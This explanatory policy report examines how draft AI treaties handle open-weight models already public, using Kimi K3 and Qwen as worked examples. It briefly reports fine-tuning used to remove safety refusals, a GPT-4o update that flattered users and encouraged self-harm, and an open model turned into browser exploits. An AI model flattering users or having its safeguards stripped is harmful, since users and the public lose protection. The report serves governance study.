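# AI treaties and model weights that are already public: exemption, hosting bans and limits on further training

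## What published weights are and why a treaty has to decide about them

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are large files of numbers called weights. During training, a cluster of chips runs the model on text or tasks, measures how far the output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this process usually for weeks. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. Training it again after the first large run is called post-training. The most common kind is fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set of examples to shift how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can cost very little compared with the first run, and anyone with the file can try it.

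Some developers keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers who release weights hold back the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But outsiders need only the file to run, copy or alter the model.

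This complicates any attempt to limit advanced AI by treaty. States can agree to stop or license new training runs, but many people will already have capable models on disk when the agreement takes effect. The treaty therefore needs a rule for existing weights, meaning weights that were public before its cut-off date, even if the rule is to leave them alone. If drafters omit existing weights from the text, they still settle the matter, but unintentionally.

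### Why a developer cannot recall a file

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Users had no say because they had never had a copy of the model. Later that year OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b as a downloadable file. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down its own copy, which would make the model harder to find, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

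A developer that controls the servers can also filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. A person who runs the model at home can leave the filters off. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly more durable. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

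The only remaining control is the licence, which is a weak legal restriction. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that Chinese military users used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence explicitly forbade it.

### The life of one file

Kimi K3 is a good example to follow because it is large, recent and well documented. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published it on 27 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Its 2.8 trillion weights are available on Hugging Face, the platform where developers most often publish open models, as 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. That is some 1.6 terabytes in all, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model at full size takes much more hardware. Dell, which offers the download through its own catalogue, pairs Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. The gap between cheap storage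 and expensive operation comes up throughout the argument about what a treaty can reach.

On the day K3 was released, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven companies already serving it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to whoever hosts a model. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months. This gives Moonshot a commercial claim on the largest hosts, but no way to switch off copies of the model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* had noted before the release that once a developer publishes weights, other companies' data centres become part of the model's distribution system.

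Mirrors are further copies of the file on another site, a file-sharing network or a private disk. One Hugging Face user has uploaded a complete second set of K3's 96 files to a personal account. The platform can see that mirror, but neither it nor anyone else can see the ones on private disks.

People also shrink the files. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy, so that a model fits on cheaper machines. Moonshot itself ships K3 in a roughly four-bit format. For many other models volunteers do the work, and one community account, Unsloth, publishes so many compressed and ready-to-tune builds that Hugging Face ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform. (A derivative is any model that someone makes by changing or combining existing weights.)

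Within three months, K3 had a prominent derivative, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3, with especially large gains on work that takes repeated rounds of coding and debugging. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face in early November. The company first cut hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A developer can make that kind of choice only before publication, and it doesn't change the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July. By 20 November, *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*, a running table by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed 18 hosted versions of K3.1 Pro, including Moonshot's own.

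Qwen, the family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates how widely published weights can spread. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is over 3 billion. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* emphasizes the discrepancy, but much of it may come from what each count includes. The Chinese trade body CCPIT notes that Alibaba counts cumulative downloads across all platforms, while Hugging Face counts only its own and so excludes those from ModelScope, a similar Chinese platform. Counts of Qwen derivatives also differ, with 151,448 on Hugging Face and more than 300,000 according to Alibaba. Hugging Face's lower figures are safer to use, as minimum estimates.

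Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, or around six thousand a month, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Most derivatives are adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour but do nothing without the base weights. Of the 134,553 derivatives in a Hugging Face snapshot, 94,320 were adapters, 28,908 were fine-tuned models and 9,564 were compressed models.

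Download counts don't show how many machines hold a copy, because one server may fetch the same file a hundred times, and one download may end up on a hundred disks inside a company. They do show that downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. In spring 2026, Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models. About half had fewer than 200 downloads ever, while the top 200 models drew 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Only a few files matter to a treaty, but nobody can count the copies of them.

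### How many there are, and how strong

Drafters usually sort models by the computation that went into training, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The standard estimate is simple:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those N is the number of active weights (104 billion of 2.8 trillion in K3.1 Pro). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses this formula to put Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, from 8 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on a gaming computer, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP now covers models of quite modest size.

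Nobody seems to have published a total for the open-weight models above the threshold in late 2026, but at least 23 can be named. The research group Epoch AI gives estimates for eight in its May 2026 table of model capabilities, all between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24, from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI. UberWeb adds two, Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large. Two older and bigger models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, appear in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25. Artificial Analysis ranks the other eleven in its November table. It gives no training totals, but if their developers used as many tokens as Alibaba did for Qwen3, even the one with the fewest active weights (6 billion) would be above the threshold.

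The real number is surely higher. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Hugging Face tracked 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters (weights) in 2026 alone. A model that uses all of its 20 billion weights for every token crosses 10^24 operations after training on about 8 trillion tokens, which is no longer a large amount. But many of the 178 use only part of their weights at a time, and some may be variants of a single training run, which Epoch would not count separately. A fair guess for the worldwide total is between several dozen and a couple of hundred, depending largely on what counts as a model.

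Older counts are little help. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, June 2024) lists 84 large downloadable models with known training compute, most of which used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but it includes both open and closed models.

All eleven models in the Artificial Analysis ranking of large open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. American companies publish weights too. Meta did much to popularise the practice with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now have open-weight model families, though both reserve their most capable systems for services they control. A treaty clause on existing weights would therefore first affect files that Chinese companies released, though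 people everywhere hold copies.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI's general index showed an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in hacking and cyber defence. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for a previous group of open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

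The smaller figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which developers cannot train on. However, K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one Artificial Analysis index in October, and Epoch's cyber comparison predates K3.1 Pro's release. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag.

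Whatever cut-off date a treaty sets, the existing weights will include models about as good as the best closed ones of only about six months earlier. In October, Epoch's researchers showed what such models can do when they used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet shipped to users, into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

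### What drafters have to choose between

People in this debate often confuse two legal ideas, grandfathering and retroactivity. Suppose a town begins to require two staircases in every new house. If the owner of an older house may keep its single staircase, the town is grandfathering the house, which means letting something that existed before the rule continue under the old terms. If the town fines the builder for having left out a second staircase years before the requirement, the rule is retroactive, because it attaches legal consequences to an act completed before the rule took effect.

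Grandfathering would let Hugging Face keep hosting Kimi K3 after a ban on new releases, while a retroactive rule would punish Moonshot for uploading it in July 2026. Many possible rules fall between these two. For example, an order to stop hosting K3 from next January would not be retroactive in this sense, because it would apply only to what platforms do from that date.

Treaty drafters have four main options for existing weights, which they can combine. They can exempt the weights, so that people may go on hosting, running and changing them. They can ban hosting and redistribution, which would make it unlawful to offer the files to others after a set date. They can limit further training, so that people may keep and run a model but not post-train it beyond some amount. Or they can limit use by controlling chips, with rules on who may operate large computing clusters and for what purposes,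 regardless of which weights are stored there.

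## What draft treaties say about weights that are already public

Only two of the drafts compared below, both versions of the same text, have a rule specifically for models that predate the treaty. Most of the others regulate AI development and leave unclear how that applies to models that are already finished. One draft, read literally, would make it illegal to keep Qwen3-8B on a gaming computer.

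### The MIRI draft

The rule for older models comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its fifteen articles come with notes explaining the reasoning behind them.

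Under Article IV, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models counts as post-training, which Article II defines to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Post-training would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

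That extension closes a loophole. Suppose Moonshot wanted to feed Kimi K3 several trillion more tokens of ordinary text. Engineers would call this continued pre-training, and without the extra sentence the company could claim the larger allowance for it. With the sentence, only the model's age matters. It makes no difference whether the weights are public, so the same ceiling covers the closed models behind ChatGPT. (K3 itself is far above the line for new models. If Moonshot used as many training tokens as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the standard estimate gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some twenty times the limit.)

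Scher and colleagues give their reason in the notes to Article IV. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights will be public when the agreement begins, so "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but states can prevent large modifications.

A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, and inspectors and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of finding those. Running a finished model is harder to detect because it takes fewer chips and, with the methods of 2025, much slower connections. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

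But infeasibility can't be the whole reason, because Scher and colleagues also let current closed models run, even though OpenAI could switch its own off tomorrow and a government could order it to. They list "running old models" among the permitted activities in a monitored data centre, and they present continued access to today's AI as a benefit of their plan. A government that already considers current models too dangerous could accept everything in the notes about public weights and still ask for limits on the closed ones.

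The exemption is also weaker than it looks, because no article grants it. The closest binding text is in Article VII, which lets the coalition's technical body restrict how chips operate in order to distinguish "permitted inference from prohibited training". If states adopted the articles without the notes, running K3 would be allowed only because no article bans it, and two other rules would limit its use. If inspectors can't tell whether a monitored data centre is complying, its owner has to turn the chips off, even if they only run old models. Article VIII also restricts research into better training methods, with no exception for research that somebody delegates to an existing model.

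None of the fifteen articles mentions hosting, possessing or deleting weights, so Hugging Face could keep K3 on its servers and anyone could mirror it. Compressing the file would probably be allowed too. Article II defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters through some search or learning method, and simply rounding the parameters to fewer bits involves neither search nor learning. Nor does averaging the weights of two models, which is one way to make a derivative. Training an adapter does count, but most adapter runs are far too small to need a report.

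A larger gap is that the articles don't stop a company from publishing a closed model it trained before the agreement. Article VIII forbids states to host or publish banned research, but the weights of a finished model are a product of research, and it would be a stretch to read the ban as covering them. The stock of public weights could therefore keep growing after the treaty began, and the additions might well be better than anything public now, since closed models are about half a year ahead. Scher and colleagues touch on this only in an appendix of preparatory steps, where they suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and the risk of biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

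Article XV has a stricter rule for states that leave. During its year's notice, a departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". Read literally, that includes K3, which members may go on using. The departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but it doesn't have to delete any files. The rule is evidently based on the view that states can prevent large-scale use of public weights by taking away the hardware.

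Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below what states already have. It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, which it listed by name. While a navy can prove that it has broken up a battleship, nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of K3. The MIRI draft sets a limit but does not require states to scrap anything.

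### The website version and the 2026 summary

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same definition of post-training and the same cap of 10^23 FLOP, but a different way of getting permission for a smaller run.

Under the MIRI paper, a company that wants to post-train K3 with 5 × 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Under Article IV of the website version, an international agency reviews the plan, and the company may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded after 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

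The website's research restrictions are also wider than the paper's. They extend to improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", so they might cover a better way of compressing K3 to fit cheaper machines. In the paper, Scher and colleagues restrict only methods that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed to develop such systems. The difference matters for existing weights because making them cheaper to run lets more people use them, without any large retraining.

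MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from May 2026, changes none of this. It repeats the three thresholds but leaves out the definition that puts every older model under the lower cap, so anyone who reads only the summary won't learn that the agreement has a rule for existing models.

### A ban on possession

The broadest rule is two years older and comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), which later reviewers also credit to Akash Wasil. It would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Offering K3 for download would count as transfer, keeping it on a disk as possession, and running it as use. There is no exemption for older models and no cut-off date. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, and the ratifying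 states would then have to outlaw every copy of K3 on their territory. Owners would presumably have to delete their copies, though Miotti doesn't mention deletion, a grace period or compensation.

Anyone who develops or uses a system trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as security requirements or outside audits. A model with one billion weights reaches 10^21 FLOP after training on about 170 billion tokens, so the rule would cover even students running small models on laptops.

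It isn't clear that Miotti meant to ban possession. In the abstract and the summary of the articles, the main provision is a ban on *developing* systems above the threshold. The ban on possession appears only in the treaty text, and it may have come from the treaties Miotti names as models, which include the Chemical Weapons Convention.

When Miotti wrote the clause, it would also have outlawed only a fairly small number of public files. As late as June 2024, most of the large downloadable models on Epoch AI's list had been trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. At least 23 are now above that level, so the same clause would today outlaw most of the open-weight models that people care about.

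Miotti provides no means of finding those files. The enforcement article covers hardware. States report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips, and inspectors check them. Miotti's example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to withdraw access through the developer's online interface, which works only while the developer has the sole copy. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in 16 bits or fewer, so a platform's lawyers could also argue that K3 is far below the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

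### Drafts about development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most aim to regulate the development of models above some amount of training computation. Under the paper's own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", government AI safety institutes would set such a threshold and audit models above it at intervals during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that development paused.

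The recommendations don't mention published weights. K3's training is finished, so there is nothing to pause, and under the general wording people could keep hosting and running it. Whether they could train it further depends on how the institutes calculate training compute. Scholefield and colleagues leave that method to the institutes and note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training. If the institutes added K3's original training to every later run, even a small fine-tune would exceed the threshold and need an audit, and no institute could keep up with the thousands of new Qwen derivatives that appear every month. Almost no derivative would need an audit if only the new operations counted. The treaty could settle this in one sentence, which would matter more to users of open models than anything else in the proposal.

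Scholefield and colleagues explain that many drafters want developers to guard their weights because a thief could remove the safety filters and fine-tune the model to make it more dangerous. K3's weights are already public, so anyone who downloads them can do the same. Security audits can't prevent this for K3, though they protect later models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds and hardware controls in eight proposals and finds that only the MIRI draft sets a fixed ceiling on post-training. *A Narrow Path*, the plan from the campaign group ControlAI, requires a developer to get a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how much computation it uses. If that applies to older models, Moonshot would have needed a licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made large gains in coding, while somebody who only changed K3's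 tone would not. Unlike a FLOP limit, this rule covers changes that use little computation but have large effects. However, somebody has to judge the effect, and people who fine-tune at home may never apply for a licence.

Miotti is also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which raises the ban threshold from 10^24 FLOP in the 2023 treaty to 10^27, and requires licences from 10^25. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also uses 10^25 and 10^27. Even K3, on the estimate above, is at about a fiftieth of the new ban threshold, so a treaty with that threshold would exempt today's public weights from the outright ban without a clause about them.

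*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a regime that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists that threshold as 10^25 FLOP and gives no separate figure for post-training. If this is the only limit, a developer could use a hundred times as much computation to train K3 further as the MIRI draft would allow.

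The campaign group PauseAI also proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues, but adds criteria for the number of parameters and for capabilities that developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers could then continue or deploy only if the model passed tests for dangerous capabilities. Every company that serves K3 to customers would need a test result first if "deploy" includes models finished before the treaty, but not if it means only new releases.

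The newest text in Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison is the MIRI draft of November 2025. The table compares four of the drafts on the options for existing weights.

| Draft | Keeping and running them | Hosting and sharing them | Training them further | Control of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed, according to the notes | No rule | Ban above 10^23 FLOP, approval needed from 10^22 | Monitoring of larger clusters; inference allowed |
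| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (website) | Allowed by silence | No rule | Same ban; 30 days without a response counts as approval | Monitoring of larger clusters; inference allowed |
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safeguards from 10^21 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | States report large concentrations of chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Allowed by silence | No rule | Depends on how the institutes count | Cloud providers report customers' computing |

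The column on hosting is the emptiest. Only Miotti covers it, with the single word "transfer".

### Do public weights make a treaty pointless?

If one of these treaties took effect tomorrow, K3 would still be on a great many disks inside and outside the member states, and inspectors could not find them all. A sceptic might conclude that the treaty would be pointless.

Özcan and colleagues write that released models "cannot be contained", and Scher and colleagues agree that states can't prevent their use. Neither group concludes that regulation is therefore pointless, and whether it is depends on what the rules are meant to achieve.

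An exemption for public weights most clearly undermines a rule when the aim is to keep a capability away from particular people. In January 2025 the US government issued an export rule on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with an exemption for published weights. The Commerce Department decided to rescind the rule four months later. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption and two other provisions made the rule largely symbolic, since every open-weight model qualified, from Llama to Qwen. The exemption also had no cut-off date, so a developer could take a future model outside the rule by publishing it. The criticism seems right, because an export control is supposed to keep a capability from an adversary, who needs only one public file to get it.

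A second LessWrong discussion, *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, argues that *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes the computing power needed for inference is the only lasting barrier. Public weights don't give a rogue group more chips, but the group needs only a trivial amount of computing to get clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help when its lab work goes wrong.

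Scher and colleagues aim instead to prevent superintelligence, and their reply to the sceptic follows from that aim. No model that anyone can download today is superintelligent. The treaty would succeed even if every existing copy of K3 remained, as long as nobody built anything much stronger. One fitting precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Neither side had to give up existing warheads, but developing larger ones became harder.

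The reply assumes that existing weights can't improve much without a large training run or a better method, and that states can prevent both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better without any training. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^23 in about two years, and the lower cap on older models would no longer leave a safety margin. A method that made fine-tuning much more effective would be worse, and they call this kind of advance a major risk to the agreement.

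This is why they want to restrict research as well as training, although they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. If a treaty restricted only training, the sceptic's claim that public weights make *any* treaty pointless would become roughly true within a few years. The claim fails if research is restricted too, because nobody could then lawfully get very far starting from those weights.

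The reply does not address misuse of models that are already public. Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive such catastrophes, and they rank them below the loss of control to a superintelligence. Their framework concentrates on training. They write that if developers had already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, and that those controls would have to be more invasive. They therefore wrote the draft on the assumption that no model that dangerous exists yet.

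The MIRI draft considered the models that existed in August 2025, which didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is more than a year old, and it concerns AI research and has little bearing on crime or war. Epoch's researchers have since built their cheap attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep doing the same. Its limits on large clusters wouldn't stop attacks that need so little computing power.

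Scher and colleagues don't have much faith in defence, the remaining option. They expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems that nobody has yet managed to harden. A freeze would help because defenders could keep patching holes while attackers' models stayed roughly as good as they were. It would help less with biological weapons, their example of a threat that may be too difficult to defend against. They include strong controls on misuse among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so they expect governments to work on the problem during the halt. Meanwhile, everybody keeps whatever was public when the treaty began, and that concession becomes more dangerous with every strong model published before then.

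## Choosing the cut-off date and identifying the models it covers

The cut-off date determines which weights count as existing. A cut-off of 1 July 2026 would put Kimi K3 under the full rules. A cut-off of 1 August would exempt K3 but not K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in early November. Moving the date by a few months can therefore change whether a particular model is exempt, and the companies that published these models will know that.

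Drafters have more legal freedom in choosing a cut-off date than people tend to assume. A rule isn't necessarily retroactive, even if it covers old files or sets a cut-off date in the past.

### What treaty law leaves alone

The default is in Article 28 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in which states set down how treaties work in general. Unless the parties intend something else, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state. (The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

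The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains the rule that a treaty does not apply to earlier events unless the parties intend it to. In one case it cites, Greece relied on a 1926 treaty to bring a claim over events of 1922 and 1923, when an older treaty with similar provisions was in force. The International Court of Justice refused to apply the 1926 treaty to those events because nothing in it called for retroactive application. But states can choose otherwise. A protocol of the 1920s protected concessions that the Ottoman authorities had granted before it existed. The court's predecessor held that the protocol also covered violations committed before it took effect, because it would otherwise have failed to protect the concessions when they most needed protection.

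The jurists' most important conclusion for weights is that if an act or situation began before a treaty entered into force and continues afterwards, the treaty applies to it from then on. They cite the case of De Becker, a Belgian journalist banned for life from publishing because of wartime collaboration. The ban began before Belgium joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but it was still in force, so the human rights commission in Strasbourg could hear his complaint.

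Suppose an AI treaty enters into force for China and the United States on 1 June 2028. Moonshot finished uploading K3 in July 2026, so by default the treaty imposes no duty on China regarding that upload. But the files are still on Hugging Face's servers in June 2028, and the company sends out a new copy with each download. A duty to stop hosting and distributing them concerns only what happens from June onwards. Possession is a situation that continues for anyone who still has the file, though the treaty doesn't cover the earlier possession of someone who deleted K3 in May. Running the model on 2 June is a new act, regardless of when the weights were released.

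So an order to delete K3 or stop running it is no more retroactive than an order to stop hosting it. Even Miotti's ban on possession, the harshest rule in any of the drafts, applies to continuing conduct. But a fine on Hugging Face for downloads it served in 2027 would be retroactive.

Liability is harder to classify. If a treaty made Moonshot pay for a cyberattack that somebody commits with K3 in 2029, the harm would be new, but Moonshot's only contribution would be the 2026 upload, which it can no longer undo. Such a rule would be hard to describe as anything but retroactive in substance, and drafters who want one should state it explicitly.

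### Criminal penalties

Treaties bind states and usually reach people and companies through national laws, where a stricter rule applies to retroactive punishment. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars courts from convicting a person for something that was not a crime when they did it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. Governments may not suspend this rule even in an emergency. The US Constitution also bans retroactive criminal laws. China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, but its criminal code contains a similar rule. States could therefore agree to a retroactive treaty and still be unable to jail anyone for publishing K3 in 2026.

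The rule doesn't protect people who keep something after a ban. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had lawfully bought liquor for his own use before the state prohibited possession, and he sued to get it back after a sheriff seized it. The US Supreme Court ruled against him because the law penalized keeping the liquor after the ban, not the earlier purchase. A law against keeping K3 could presumably survive the same objection, though in the United States it would also have to respect free speech protections. It would still be harsh on somebody who had forgotten about a download on an old disk, so a ban on possession needs a grace period and probably also a requirement that the person knew about the file.

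### Four possible dates

Suppose governments announce negotiations on 1 March 2027 and sign a treaty on 1 September, and it enters into force on 1 June 2028. They could use any of those dates as the cut-off or specify an earlier one in the treaty.

| Cut-off date | Time to publish after the announcement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed past date (say, 1 January 2027) | None | Models lose the exemption even if nobody had mentioned a treaty when they came out |
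| Announcement (1 March 2027) | None | Somebody has to decide which statement counts as the announcement |
| Signature (1 September 2027) | 6 months | Developers can publish throughout the negotiations |
| Entry into force (1 June 2028) | 15 months | Nobody knows the date in advance, and it can differ between states |

Scher and colleagues use the treaty's entry into force as the cut-off in their definition of post-training. That date depends on when states ratify the treaty, and ratification can be very slow. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years to enter into force.

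Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally enters into force for a state that joins late on the day that state consents. If the cut-off moved with that day, a developer in a country that joined in 2030 could keep releasing exempt models for two years longer than everyone else, and people everywhere could download them. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether they mean the date the treaty first enters into force or the date it does so for the state concerned.

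The cut-off also depends on when somebody created the AI, not when the weights became public. This suits a draft that mainly limits training, but it is a poor test for exempting public weights. Outsiders can see when a model appears on Hugging Face, but they usually can't see when its training ended. The test also gives companies a reason to finish large training runs before the deadline, and they could still publish the resulting models later.

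The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with both problems. UNODA's *Text of the Treaty* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after that date, so no government could gain the status by hurrying a test. The cut-off stayed the same for states that joined later. The drafters also tied the status to an explosion, which other governments could detect, so a secret stockpile didn't count. Publication of a model's weights is similarly visible, which makes it a better marker than the end of a training run.

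The NPT's 1967 cut-off date caused lasting resentment because it let five states keep their weapons while everyone else had to do without. Outlook India, a news magazine, ties India's refusal to join to the date, which divided the world into haves and have-nots. IDSA's *NPT@50*, an analysis by an Indian defence institute, argues from archival documents that the complaint about discrimination partly hid other interests, including domestic pressure for a bomb after China's tests. Still, the date gave India a principled objection to use.

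Such a cut-off date doesn't necessarily make a treaty fail. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 more countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons, but only five built them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. It is debatable how much of this was due to the treaty.

India's complaint about the 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly applies to public weights, because a cut-off for weights would exempt files rather than states. People in Delhi could use an exempt file as freely as people in Beijing. Developers would have more reason to complain. A company that had planned to release its model the day after the cut-off would be unable to, while its rivals' models stayed on the market, possibly for good. American negotiators may also dislike an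 exemption that mostly benefits Chinese companies, although the MIRI draft would also let American companies keep running their closed models.

### The rush to publish

A company might finish a model stronger than K3.1 Pro in December 2027, three months after signature. If the cut-off is entry into force, the company can publish at once and the model stays exempt, but if it waits until June, it may never be able to publish. This gives even a company that would like three more months of safety testing a reason to skip them. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro, and a developer in a hurry could easily drop that kind of step.

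Similar things have happened before other bans. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture of certain assault weapons but exempted guns that people already lawfully owned. Manufacturers sharply increased production before the ban took effect. Japan commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* in October 1921, less than three weeks before the Washington naval conference opened. The American plan treated the ship as unfinished, so Japan would have had to scrap it. Japan insisted that it was complete, and kept it. In exchange, the United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain won the right to build two new ones.

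In the example, developers could rush to publish weights during the nine months between signature and entry into force. If open-weight models kept improving at their usual pace, the exempt models would be nine months more advanced than with a cut-off at signature. The best closed models are about half a year ahead of the open ones, so the difference would grow to about fifteen months if a closed developer published its best model on the last day. This is less likely, because the company would be giving away its main product and would have little reason to do so if the treaty let it keep selling access. The number of public model files would grow either way. At the rate of early 2026, users would publish some fifty thousand new derivatives of Qwen alone in those nine months.

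Existing treaty law offers only weak protection. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Once it has formally consented, the duty lasts until the treaty enters into force, unless that is "unduly delayed". But the duty binds only the state, and the company in the example is private. A government that ordered or paid for the release would have trouble defending itself, but one that merely allowed it could argue that it had done nothing.

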